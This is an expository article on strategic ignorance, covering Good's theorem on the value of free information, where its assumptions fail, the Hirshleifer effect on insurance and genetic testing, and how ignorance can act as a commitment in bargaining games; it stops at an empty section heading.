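# Strategic ignorance: when knowing more makes an agent worse off

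## Why free information normally cannot hurt

Strategic ignorance means declining free information because the expected outcome is better without it. A politician practises it when she moves her investments into a blind trust, where a trustee manages them without telling her what she owns. An ordinary investor would want to know. But if voters find out that the politician knowingly holds shares in a steel company, they have reason to suspect every vote she casts on steel tariffs, even if the shares never sway her. *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, a survey of formal models by Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, interprets the trust as a signal to voters that she acts for everybody, and as protection against later accusations of self-dealing.

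Her refusal goes against a presumption common in economics, statistics and the philosophy of rational choice, that a rational agent never expects to do worse by receiving a fact for free. If the fact is useless, the agent can ignore it and choose as it would have without it. The claim that advanced AI agents would gather information whatever their final goals rests on the same presumption. The British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of it in 1967. Since the proof is valid, strategic ignorance can make sense only where one of its assumptions fails.

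### States, acts and signals

Good worked in the framework of the American statistician L. J. Savage. An agent chooses among acts without knowing which of several states of the world is true. The state covers everything that affects the outcome and is outside the agent's control. The act and the state together determine a payoff. In the general theory, this payoff is a utility, a number for how much the agent values the outcome. The agent assigns a probability to each state, and an act's expected utility is the average of its payoffs across the states, weighted by those probabilities. On this theory, a rational agent picks an act with the highest expected utility.

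Suppose a sponsor has sealed a number in an envelope, and the number is equally likely to be even or odd. The agent can enter the sponsor's draw (act A), which pays 10 if the number is even (state 1) and 0 if it is odd (state 2), or spend the day at work (act B) for a sure 4. Entering has an expected payoff of 5, which is more than the 4 from working, so the agent enters.

A signal is an observation whose probability depends on the true state. Suppose a friend glimpsed the number, reports it as even or odd, and is right 80% of the time. The agent updates by conditionalization, which means it replaces each probability with the probability given what it has learned. After a report of "even", the probability of state 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, entering is worth 8, and the agent enters. After "odd", it falls to 0.2, entering is worth 2, and the agent goes to work for 4. The two reports are equally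 likely, so the agent's expected payoff before the friend speaks is 6.

The value of information is the agent's expected payoff with a signal before choosing, minus its expected payoff without one. Here that is 6 minus 5, or 1. A friend who is never wrong raises the expected payoff to 7 (the agent wins 10 half the time and earns 4 the other half), so his report is worth 2. The report of a friend who is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even after he reports "odd" the draw has an expected payoff of 4.5, which is more than 4, so the agent enters whatever he says.

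The friend who is right 80% of the time will sometimes do harm. One time in ten, the number is even but he reports "odd", and the agent gets 4 instead of 10. Four times in ten, the number is odd and he says so, and the agent gets 4 instead of nothing. The expected loss is 0.6 and the expected gain is 1.6. Neth makes the general point in *Rational Aversion to Information* that learning may mislead by bad luck, but on Good's argument it cannot make the agent foreseeably worse off.

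### Good's theorem and its proof

Write $P(s)$ for the probability of state $s$, $u(a,s)$ for the payoff of act $a$ in that state, and $e$ for a signal the agent might receive. An agent that chooses at once can expect

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

An agent that receives the signal first and then chooses can expect

$$V_{\text{informed}} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid e)\,u(a,s).$$

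Good's theorem is that $V_{\text{informed}} \geq V_{\text{now}}$, so the value of free information is never negative. It is positive unless the same act is best whichever signal arrives.

The proof needs only the observation that the informed agent can always copy the uninformed one:

1. Let $a^*$ be the act that looks best without the signal. The informed agent could resolve to take $a^*$ whatever it hears. Its probabilities after the possible signals average out to its present probabilities, so this stubborn policy has an expected payoff of exactly $V_{\text{now}}$.
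2. After each signal, the agent in fact takes the act that is best given that signal. By definition this act does at least as well as $a^*$, given the signal.
3. An average of numbers that are each at least as large is itself at least as large. Hence $V_{\text{informed}}$ is no smaller than $V_{\text{now}}$, and it is larger if even one possible signal would make the agent strictly prefer something other than $a^*$.

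Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the signals an agent might receive to the States of the US under a tax system. Suppose a government wants the highest total net income and plans to use one tax regime for the whole country. It could do no worse by choosing the best regime for each State instead, since each State would do at least as well under its own regime as under the common one.

Skyrms also shows this with a graph in *The Value of Knowledge*. It plots the agent's best expected payoff against its probability for state 1. In the envelope example, the line is flat at 4 until the probability reaches 0.4, where entering the draw becomes the better act, and then rises straight to 10. Because the line bends upward, it never rises above a straight chord between two of its points. The friend's report moves the agent's probability from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8. At 0.5, the chord between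 those points is at 6, which is the expected payoff of waiting for the report, while the line is at 5. The 55% friend moves the probability only to 0.45 or 0.55. Both points lie on the same straight stretch, so the chord coincides with the line and the agent gains nothing by waiting.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was addressing a puzzle raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer the probability that it wins given everything she knows to the probability given only that the champion jockey will ride, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good replied that she can expect to bet better on the fuller evidence. Others had seen this before him. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Savage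 proved a form of the result in 1954. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer analysed the value of sampling in 1961, and David Blackwell studied the related question of when one experiment serves every decision maker at least as well as another.

### What the proof takes for granted

According to Neth, the theorem seems to imply that a rational agent may always accept free information before a decision, and must accept it if it is relevant. This strong conclusion takes only a few lines of algebra to prove, but it depends a good deal on the theorem's assumptions.

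The theorem assumes that the agent holds a single probability function and maximizes expected utility. Some theories of rational choice drop one of these assumptions. The paper *When Ignorance Is Bliss* describes cases where an agent who represents uncertainty by a set of probability functions does better to ignore a signal relevant to its task. One reason is dilation, in which new information leaves the agent more uncertain. Whether this counts against the theorem or against the rival theories is disputed. Neth quotes decision theorists who think it counts against the rival theories and treat willingness to accept free evidence as a test that a theory of rational choice should pass.

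The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalize on what it learns and then choose the best act by its current goals. Skyrms gives an example of each way this can fail. In one, a prisoner's captor is about to implant a worm that will make the prisoner update on the opposite of what he observes. In the other, a compulsive loser updates perfectly and then picks the worst act available. Neth points out that the requirement concerns the agent's confidence in itself, so the theorem does not cover an agent that always conditionalizes but is not certain that it will.

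Skyrms shows that the theorem does not require the agent to conditionalize on a precise proposition. The evidence can be vague, or the agent can change its opinion just by thinking further. The theorem requires that if the agent supposes it will end up with a probability of 0.7 for rain, its present probability for rain on that supposition is also 0.7, and the same goes for every other probability it might reach. An agent that meets this condition regards the coming change of mind as learning.

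The states must also not depend on what the agent does, including the act of looking. Skyrms gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. Looking can also matter when it doesn't physically change anything. The online essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reliable predictor who has filled two boxes. If she predicted that the agent would look out of the window to check for rain, she put 1 dollar in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she predicted that it would not look, she put 2 dollars in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it does not look, it takes the white box, which is worth 1 dollar in expectation. If it looks, it becomes confident that she predicted this and takes the black box, which is worth only 50 cents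 by its earlier probabilities. The weather does not affect what is in the boxes. Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle about a predictor, raises a related difficulty for agents who treat their own choices as evidence.

In Good's formula, other people's actions are part of the state, so the proof assumes that other people do not react to the agent's learning. But voters who watch a politician's finances do react, and so do insurers, rivals and opponents in a negotiation. Much of the literature on strategic ignorance is about these reactions.

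Ahmed and Salow add the assumption that the possible pieces of evidence do not overlap. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance reveals the direction only to within one step, so if the hand points at 53, the agent learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Someone offers two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the number is odd and the other paying a dollar if it is even. Without looking, the agent buys neither, since each is worth 50 cents. If it looks and the number is odd, two of the three remaining possibilities are even, so it buys the bet on even and loses. Likewise, if the number is even, it buys the bet on odd and loses. Since the agent can work this out in advance, it should prefer not to look. The example requires that the agent cannot tell exactly which evidence it has received, and many philosophers deny that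 this can happen. Ahmed and Salow reply that a supposed platitude should not depend on such a contested claim about perception. That seems fair, but the theorem still holds for any agent that can tell exactly which evidence it has received.

The theorem applies only to an agent that uses its own probabilities to evaluate its own learning. Neth notes that Good himself found, in a 1974 paper, that the argument does not extend to deciding whether someone else should learn more before choosing.

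### Which refusals are strategic

People turn down information for many reasons that are consistent with Good's theorem. Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel, whose definition Kornhauser quotes, call any conscious choice not to seek or use information "deliberate ignorance". Strategic ignorance is narrower because it concerns only free information, meaning a signal that costs nothing to receive and leaves the agent's options and goals unchanged.

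One simple reason to ignore information is that using it takes time, which is why a shopper does not read every review of a vacuum cleaner. Another fairly simple reason is that information can distract. Trimmer and colleagues discuss a wild salmon fishery where a model with many biological details, fitted to too few data, may guide decisions worse than a crude model that leaves out most of those details. The harm comes from how the modellers handle the data, and the same data would not harm someone who gave them their proper weight.

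People may also avoid information because it would be unpleasant to know. Someone with one parent who carries the mutation for Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and may refuse the test because certainty would be hard to live with. Such a person cares about the belief itself as well as how to act on it. A reader who avoids the plot summary of a crime novel is in a milder version of the same position. The summary is not free under the definition above, because it takes away the option of reading the novel in suspense. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* nevertheless treats the case as a failure of the theorem, because a reader who has learned who the villain is would now rather read a biography.

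Wheeler describes a more general reply, a piece of Bayesian lore on which every supposed exception to Good's principle involves a hidden downside to learning. Once that downside is counted, the problem is an ordinary trade-off. The lore seems right for reviews, medical tests and novels. But applying it to every case makes the principle empty, because any information with a bad consequence would then not count as free. The politician pays nothing for a list of her shares, and the list need not upset or distract her. She is worse off only because of what voters do when they know that she has read it.

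### Known and secret learning

To tell whether harm comes from a fact itself or from other people's response to the agent knowing it, one can compare known learning, which the other parties are aware of and can react to, with secret learning, which they neither observe nor suspect.

In the envelope example, information can hurt the agent if the sponsor can cut the prize from 10 to 3 before the agent chooses. She offers 10 to attract people who are guessing, but cuts the prize if she sees that someone has learned the number, because that person will enter only when she has to pay. An agent that does not know the number enters and expects 5. If the sponsor knows that the agent is informed, the prize of 3 is less than the day's wage of 4, so the agent works and gets 4. An agent that has learned the number in secret enters when the number is even, works when it is odd, and expects 7. Compared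 with not knowing the number, the same perfect signal is worth plus 2 to the agent if received secretly and minus 1 if received openly.

The proof fails at its first step. The informed agent can still enter the draw whatever it has heard, but the draw no longer pays the same, so copying the uninformed agent no longer earns it 5. Promising to disregard the number would not help unless the sponsor had some reason to believe the promise. Voters are in the sponsor's position when they ask a politician for a blind trust. They cannot check whether the politician disregards what she knows, but they can see that a trustee stands between her and the facts.

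Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, study small games and find that extra information can have almost any combination of effects. It can benefit both players, only the one who receives it, or only the one who does not, or it can hurt both. The only exception they identify is zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and even these are exempt only under certain conditions. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, describe a class of games in which every player benefits from more information. Blackwell's comparison of experiments, which involves no opponents, is a special case.

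Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to the usual way of presenting cases in which information hurts a player. People compare the equilibria of two games, one in which the player is uninformed and one in which the same player is informed. At an equilibrium, no player would gain by changing strategy alone. But the opponents in the second game know that they are playing a different game, so more has changed than one player's information. Neyman places both situations inside a single larger game and shows that a player whose information alone improves cannot be worse off at equilibrium.

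Good's result also covers secret learning. If the other parties neither observe nor suspect that the agent has learned something, they behave as they would have anyway. Their behaviour is then a fixed part of the state, and Good's proof applies as if the agent were alone. Secret learning can still hurt an agent that will misuse what it learns, or one that is dealing with someone who predicted that it would look.

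## Public news that makes insurance impossible

People can insure each other against a loss only while they do not know which of them will suffer it. Suppose Ana and Ben own farms on opposite banks of a river that will flood one side this year, with each side equally likely. The dry farm will yield 100 and the flooded one nothing. Each farmer's utility is the square root of their wealth, so 100 gives a utility of 10 and 50 gives 7.07. Both are therefore risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing.

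If the farmers agree to split the harvest before anyone knows which farm will flood, each gets 50 and a utility of 7.07. If a forecaster announces which farm will flood before they sign, the owner of the dry farm has no reason to share. Each farmer then ends up with either 100 or nothing, for an expected utility of 5, so the announcement lowers each farmer's expected utility by 2.07. A sure 25 would also give a utility of 5, so each would give up as much as half of a 50 share to keep the forecaster quiet until they have signed.

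Now suppose that only Ana hears the forecast and Ben doesn't suspect that she has. She signs if her farm will flood and makes an excuse if it will stay dry. She gets 50 or 100 with equal chances, so her expected utility is 8.54 and the forecast is worth 1.46 to her. Ben gets 50 if his farm stays dry and nothing if it floods, so his expected utility is 3.54. If he knew she had heard the forecast, he would take her willingness to sign as proof that his farm was safe, and he would refuse.

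| Who hears the forecast before they sign | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Both, by public announcement | 5 | 5 |
| Ana, and Ben knows it | 5 | 5 |
| Ana, in secret | 8.54 | 3.54 |

The forecast is true, and Ana and Ben both understand it. Whoever owns the dry farm acts sensibly by keeping the harvest, and is glad of the announcement afterwards, having 100 instead of 50. But judged beforehand, when neither knows who that will be, the announcement makes both of them worse off. Good's proof does not apply, because sharing takes two people, and neither can act as if uninformed once the other no longer wants to share.

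### Private and social value

Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits Jacques Drèze with first observing that information may have a negative value, and Hirshleifer with working out the idea for a whole economy.

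Hirshleifer's main example is slightly different. Everyone has 100 units of corn today. Next year, everyone will have 200 units if the year is good (probability 0.6) or 80 if it is bad (probability 0.4). People can trade claims to next year's corn that pay out only in a good year or only in a bad year. Since everyone is identical, nobody trades.

If one person secretly learns that the year will be good, she can sell her claims to bad-year corn, which she alone knows to be worthless, and use the proceeds to buy another 133 units of good-year corn. The chance to learn secretly which kind of year is coming raises her expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. But if everyone learns it at once, prices adjust immediately, nobody can profit from trading, and people consume what they would have consumed anyway, so expected utility stays at 9.54.

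Hirshleifer derives the negative value in a short passage later in the paper, where people start with different holdings, as Ana and Ben do. He argues that an announcement before trading adds a risk about who will be rich to the existing risk about the harvest. Risk-averse people would therefore pay an outsider who knew how the harvest would turn out not to tell them until they had traded.

### Paying for useless foreknowledge

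Hirshleifer also claimed that people may spend real resources on "foreknowledge", his word for early news of something that everyone will eventually find out, even when it does society no good. Ana would pay up to about 22 for the secret forecast, although it won't save any grain, and Ben has the same incentive. If both secretly buy it, the one with the dry farm always makes an excuse, and each expects 5 minus the price of the forecast. Yet if the forecast is cheap, each does better by buying it whatever the other does. If Ben has bought it, Ana expects about 5 if she buys it too and 3.54 if she doesn't.

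This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a worse result for both. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 4*, uses the same comparison for a 1985 model by Diamond, in which investors can pay for private signals about a share. In that model, a public announcement by the company may help, because it can make the private signals not worth buying. This saves their cost and stops investors from taking lopsided positions based on them. But the announcement also reveals some of the risk before investors can share it, and either effect can be larger.

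Disagreement gives people another reason to spend too much on public information. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and shows which horse is fastest, information worth only $5 to society. An owner convinced that his horse will win might expect to make $90 from betting on it, which isn't enough to pay for the race, but several such owners would share the cost. Unlike Ana and Ben, these owners cannot all be right. Hirshleifer thought this incentive to produce too much public information was probably more important than the aversion to news that is now named after him.

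Economists had argued that inventors do too little research because others can copy their ideas. Hirshleifer pointed out that an inventor is also the first to know how an invention will change prices, and can profit by trading on that knowledge. Eli Whitney spent years trying, largely without success, to defend his patent on the cotton gin, when he might have profited by speculating in cotton or in the land that grew it. Hirshleifer did not conclude that patents were unnecessary, since such profits might be larger or smaller than the reward an inventor needs.

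### When public news does no harm

The loss depends on people disliking risk. If Ana and Ben cared only about their average harvest, each would expect 50 with or without an agreement, and the announcement would not hurt them. Hatchondo reports Schlee's result that, when people can trade only after the news, better information typically makes everyone worse off if the total to be shared is certain, as it is for Ana and Ben. The same holds if some people are indifferent to risk and so could insure the others, or if the economy behaves as though it contained a single representative person.

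The news also does harm only if it arrives before people have agreed to share the risk. If Ana and Ben have already signed a binding agreement, the forecast doesn't undo it. Hirshleifer thought it more reasonable to assume that people have traded before the news comes out, in which case they have no reason to pay for it or to suppress it.

Traders in financial markets seem to prepare in this way. Hatchondo cites a study by Banerjee and Seccia of interest-rate futures, contracts that can protect people against changes in interest rates. Trading was abnormally heavy on the day before scheduled meetings of the US Federal Reserve, but not before two surprise rate cuts in January and April 2001. The surprise cuts may therefore have caught some people unprotected, assuming part of the usual extra trading is for protection and not speculation.

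Smith doubts that earlier trading removes the problem entirely, because people enter markets at different times. If accounts revealed all of a company's future earnings today, someone who started work next year would have no stock market left in which to share the risk. Some risks also have no market at all. People may be unable to enforce an agreement, or may face the risk before they own anything to trade.

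The other way to avoid the loss is for people to act on the news. If the forecast gave Ana and Ben time to move their seed to the dry farm, it might be worth more to them than the insurance it destroyed. Hirshleifer lets people in his corn economy invest a little of today's corn to produce more in either a good year or a bad year, but not both. A public announcement then leads everyone to make the right investment. But someone who is the only one to know that the year will be good still invests for a bad year, because claims to bad-year corn continue to sell at the old, higher price.

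In *The Two Faces of Information*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021) weigh this benefit against the lost insurance. In their model, people cannot sign contracts that pay out according to who suffers a loss. Each person owns a piece of capital, such as a machine, without knowing how productive it will be. As long as nobody knows, people can spread the risk by selling their own capital at a price based on average productivity and buying small amounts of everyone else's. Once the productivities are public, this trade stops, but people can adjust how much they work to suit the capital they have.

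Whether public news raises or lowers welfare depends on how much people gain by adjusting their work compared with trading capital. When trading costs little and capital matters a lot in production, the news lowers welfare, even though it is accurate and free. People would still use it if someone published it. Withholding it still doesn't produce the best outcome, because sellers ignore how their capital helps other people spread their risks, and so they sell too little.

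News can even help people insure each other. In Hatchondo's own model, poorer investors would like to sell risky shares to richer ones. But a poor investor assumes that many others are also poor and want to sell, so he takes any given price as a sign that the shares are better than they look and is reluctant to sell. More precise information brings investors' beliefs closer together, which increases trade, and the gain from that trade can outweigh the Hirshleifer effect.

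### Genetic tests and insurance

Genetic testing creates the same problem in practice. Before anyone takes a test, people who may carry a harmful mutation can buy insurance at a price that reflects their average risk. If insurers see the test results, carriers may have to pay more or go without cover. Hatchondo cites a survey of relatives of people with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer linked to the BRCA1 gene, in which 57% declined a free test. The risk of losing health insurance was only one of the reasons they gave, so the figure does not show how many would have taken the test if their insurance had been safe.

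A woman who learns that she carries the BRCA1 mutation can be screened more often, so a woman who refuses the test may protect her insurance but harm her health. Hatchondo mentions that people have similarly refused a free test for Huntington's disease. Because that disease has no cure, they give up less medical benefit by refusing.

Lawmakers can try to separate the two effects by letting people learn their results while forbidding insurers to use them. In the US, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act does this for health insurance. It does not cover life insurance, as *Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance* (2025) points out, and life insurers can see test results in an applicant's medical records. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026), Australia's Parliament passed an Act in April 2026 that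 makes it an offence, from 8 October 2026, to seek or use protected genetic information in life insurance underwriting. Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage* (2026) reports that the ban also covers whether applicants or their relatives have taken a test, but that insurers may still use diagnosed conditions and symptoms.

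The Australian Human Rights Commission's *New protections end genetic discrimination in life insurance* welcomed the law for removing a powerful disincentive to testing. But the law also puts someone who has taken a test in roughly the position Ana is in when she has the forecast in secret. That person can buy more cover after a bad result and less after a good one, while the insurer has to charge the same either way. If enough people do this, premiums will rise for everyone else. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) models a compromise in which customers may disclose part of what they know, such as that their result is one of several, without saying which. In its model of a single insurer, this could make insurance considerably more efficient, but that is only one of several possible equilibria.

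Another option is to give insurers the information late. Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Latency*, model a policyholder whose health changes over time and whose insurer raises the price or refuses renewal if the latest report is bad enough. An older report is less likely to show a deterioration, but it leaves the insurer less certain about the policyholder's present health, and the insurer charges for that uncertainty. If losing cover would hurt the policyholder enough, some delay is better for them than none. But if a law or contract can stop the insurer from acting on bad news, the policyholder does at least as well with that restriction and fresh information as with delay. This favours laws like Australia's, provided that regulators can enforce them.

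### Other ways information lowers welfare in markets

Other work from 2025 and 2026 describes several ways information can lower welfare in financial markets, most of them unrelated to insurance. *Revealing information -- or not -- in a social network of traders* (2026) is the closest to Hirshleifer's corn economy. In it, traders can pass on what they know to their contacts. Sharing information changes the price and shifts gains between traders without changing the total.

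Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, find that traders may spend too much or too little on private information, a problem they distinguish from Hirshleifer's overspending. A trader who acts on a noisy signal pushes the price in the wrong direction and distorts what other people buy, which is a reason to rely on the signal less. But his trades also make the price more informative for everyone else, which is a reason to rely on it more. A simple tax on transactions, a popular remedy for speculation, corrects neither problem and can make matters worse.

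Information can also do harm by making buyers suspicious. In *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (2025), a seller visits buyers in private, and no buyer knows how many others have already turned the seller down. With more or better-informed buyers, the market contains more information about the asset, but each buyer also has more reason to fear that others have seen something bad. Whether trade becomes more efficient depends on the kind of information buyers have.

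Public information can be harmful when people give it too much weight because they expect others to rely on it. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) finds that noisy public news lowers total welfare only in networks where some people are unusually central and many others try to match their actions. The central people overreact to the news, and their followers spread the error.

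Detailed market data can also make lenders less careful. Texas McCombs' *Too Much Transparency Can Hurt Financial Markets* describes finance scholar Michael Sockin's model of corporate bonds and the short-term loans that investors use to buy them. When lenders know less about individual trades, they are stricter about collateral, so investors choose their bonds more carefully. Sockin suggests that regulators publish general information on bond prices but fewer details of each trade.

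## Information that costs a bargainer the power to commit

Ana and Ben could insure each other only before the forecast, because afterwards the owner of the dry farm would refuse to share. Information can similarly hurt bargainers even when there is no risk to share and only one of them learns anything. It changes what that person will want to do, and if the other side can foresee the change, it can act first to take advantage of it.

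The informed bargainer loses a commitment, which is a limit on her later choices that others can see and that holds even when breaking it would benefit her. Ignorance can commit her when a promise would not, because she cannot react to a fact she has no way of finding out, even if she would like to.

### The game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each must either swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets 0.

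Suppose neither Carla nor Dev can see what the other driver is doing until it is too late to react. If Dev swerves with probability $p$, Carla expects a payoff of $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$ from swerving and $4p$ from going straight. These are equal when $p$ is one half, so in the only symmetric equilibrium each driver swerves half the time and expects a payoff of 2.

Now suppose Dev knows that Carla will see his move before she makes hers. He goes straight. Carla then gets 1 if she swerves and 0 if she goes straight, so she swerves. She could announce beforehand that she will go straight whatever he does, but he has no reason to believe her.

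If Carla can see Dev's move and he doesn't suspect it, he still swerves half the time. She goes straight when he swerves and swerves when he goes straight, so her expected payoff is 2.5. Dev also does better than in blind play, because they never crash.

| What the drivers see | Carla's expected payoff | Dev's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's move | 2 | 2 |
| Carla sees Dev's move, and he knows it | 1 | 4 |
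| Carla sees Dev's move in secret | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Carla could avoid the loss by wearing a blindfold that Dev can see. She could also lock her steering wheel so that the car can only go straight, and then seeing his move would do her no harm. But Dev has the same reason to lock his own wheel first, so both may lock their wheels and crash.

When the drivers are blind, Chicken has two other equilibria, in which one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves. If Carla was going to be the one who swerved, she would get 1 anyway and lose nothing by being able to see. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, point out that when a game has several equilibria, the choice of which to compare is arbitrary. They give an example without this problem, in which two firms making the same product decide how much to produce.

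Suppose two firms sell at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the first firm knows that the second will see its output before choosing, it makes 6 units. The second firm's best reply is to make 3, which brings the price down to 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the second earns 9. The second firm would like to threaten to make 4 units regardless, but once the first has made 6, carrying out the threat would earn it 8 instead of 9. If the second firm had seen the first's output without the first knowing, it would have found the 4 units it expected and earned 16.

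### Threats and demands that do not arrive

The economist Thomas Schelling made ignorance part of the theory of bargaining in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) and *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat works by changing what its target does, so it is useless if the target never receives it. One of his examples is a child crying too loudly to hear a parent's threat. A kidnapper cannot easily extort a family he cannot contact, and he has less reason to take a hostage if he knows this in advance.

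A bargainer can be worse off for seeing the other side's demand. Suppose two people can share 100 if their demands add up to no more than that, and otherwise get nothing. If the first demands 99, knowing the second will see this before choosing, the second can only ask for the remaining 1 or get nothing. But if the first knows that the second will not see the demand, asking for 99 is likely to leave both with nothing.

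In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (2009), Poulsen and Roos tested this with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen. Pairs divided 100 points in each of 15 rounds, with new partners drawn at random. Before player A made a demand, player B decided whether to see it. In one version, A learned what B had decided. In another, A knew only that B had this choice.

The prediction is that B will refuse to look in the first version, where A can observe the decision, and will look in the second, where A cannot. When A could observe the decision, fewer than 40% of B players refused in the first round, but more than 85% did towards the end. The average refusal rate was 70.7% in this version, 18.2% in the second, and 11.2% in a third, where B decided after A had made the demand. A could guess that these B players would look, so they were not learning in secret.

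The results suggest that people can learn to refuse harmful information, though most did not see the point at first. They were much quicker to accept information when it was useful. The two main figures come from only 36 and 22 B players. The theory also needs an extra assumption to predict that B gains by refusing, because any two demands that add up to 100 are an equilibrium when B cannot see A's demand. Poulsen and Roos assume that people settle on an equal split.

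Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, showed each pair of participants two games and asked each person whether they wanted to learn, at no cost, which one the pair would play. Each person learned the other's choice before play began. In the three environments tested, the pair saw two games of common interests, two games of conflicting interests, or one of each.

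A player who doesn't know which of two games is being played has to act the same way in both, and the other player can respond to that. Participants in a study by Kandel and colleagues recognized that giving up information could lead their counterpart to cooperate more, and their tendency to do so matched the predictions for rational players. But the experimenters guaranteed that each refusal was genuine and that the other player heard about it, whereas a negotiator who claims not to have read a document usually has to prove it.

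### Employers and customers who keep their distance

An employer may do better not to learn why an employee failed. In Jacques Crémer's model in *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995), a principal, such as an employer, relies on the threat of dismissal to make an agent work. If the employer learns that a capable employee failed through bad luck, he will want to keep her. An employee who expects this has less reason to work hard.

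Suppose half of all new employees are able, and only they know it. An able employee's project succeeds with probability 0.9 if she works hard and 0.5 if she doesn't. Other employees always fail. The job lasts two years, a success is worth 100 to the manager, and nobody works hard in the second year because there is no longer a job to keep. If the manager sees only the results, he replaces anyone who fails in the first year. If able employees value the job enough, they then work hard in that year, and the manager's expected total over the two years is 81.25.

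If employees know that the manager will investigate each failure, the able ones can count on staying and have no reason to work hard. He keeps better employees, but his expected payoff is only 62.5. If he investigated in secret, he would get the first year's hard work and also keep the able employees who were unlucky, for an expected payoff of 82.5. A contract that requires dismissal after any failure may not solve the problem, because he and an unlucky able employee would both want to cancel it.

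In the related hold-up problem, a party that has to invest before bargaining fears that the other party will then take all the gains. Taneva and Wiseman (2021), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, cite several models in which the party with the bargaining power can encourage investment by publicly committing not to learn what the other party knows.

Suppose a workshop has to spend 10 on a special tool before it can make a part worth 120 to a car manufacturer. After buying the tool, the workshop learns whether the part will cost 20 or 60 to make, each equally likely. The manufacturer then makes a single offer. If the manufacturer will also learn the cost, it will offer exactly that amount. The workshop would then never recover the 10, so it does not buy the tool and both sides get nothing.

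If the manufacturer cannot find out the cost, its best offer is 60, which the workshop always accepts. An offer of 20 would save money but be rejected half the time. The manufacturer makes a profit of 60, and the workshop expects 10 after paying for the tool. If the manufacturer learned the cost in secret, it could wait until the workshop had bought the tool and then expect a profit of 80. The workshop therefore has good reason to ask for more than a promise not to look.

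Taneva and Wiseman mention that companies may limit their ability to see employees' individual test results so that more employees take training and licensing courses. They also cite a model by Whitmeyer in which someone who commits to seeing only a blurred version of another person's action may learn more than by seeing it clearly, because the blurring changes how the other person acts.

### Buyers who know only part of what they would pay

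A buyer can also gain by limiting what she knows about her own preferences. Suppose a product is worth between 0 and 100 to her, with every value equally likely, and costs the seller nothing to make. The seller names a price and she takes it or leaves it. If she knows only the average value, the seller charges 50 and she gains nothing on average. If she knows the exact value, 50 is still the seller's best price, but she buys only when the product is worth more than that, so her expected gain is 12.5.

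Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, ask which signal about a good's value to her would be best for the buyer. The seller knows what kind of signal she receives but not its result. When every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the best signal lowers the price to about 20.4, and she always buys. Her expected gain is 29.6, more than twice what she would get if she knew the exact value.

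The signal gives her an estimate of the value between 20.4 and 87.3. For any price $p$ in that range, the probability that her estimate is at least $p$ is $20.4/p$. If the seller doubles the price from 20.4 to 40.8, he sells half as often. Economists call this unit-elastic demand. He earns 20.4 on average at any price in this range, so he is willing to charge the lowest. The buyer cannot push the price any lower, because her estimates must average 50 and can't be more spread out than the true values.

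| What the buyer knows | Price | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average value | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The exact value | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| The best partial signal | 20.4 | 29.6 | 20.4 |
| The exact value, while the seller thinks she has the partial signal | 20.4 | 31.7 | 16.2 |

The last row shows why the buyer may find it hard to stay partly ignorant. Once the price is 20.4, she would like to know the product's exact value so she can turn it down when it is worth less. A seller who suspects she will find out has no reason to keep the price so low.

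In *Learning Before Trading*, Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021) study a buyer who privately chooses how much to learn about a good's value to her. If learning is free, there are several equilibria, which the buyer and seller rank the same way. In the best one, the buyer learns her exact value. If learning is costly, the outcome approaches the worst of these equilibria as the cost approaches zero. Very cheap information can therefore leave both sides worse off than free information would.

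*The value of ignorance* describes a similar advantage for someone about to agree a contract, such as a supplier who could find out a fact that affects the payoffs. The paper shows that, when there are two possible states, the supplier gains from the possibility that it has remained uninformed. In equilibrium, it is never perfectly informed, even if more information costs nothing.

### Refusing a signal in public

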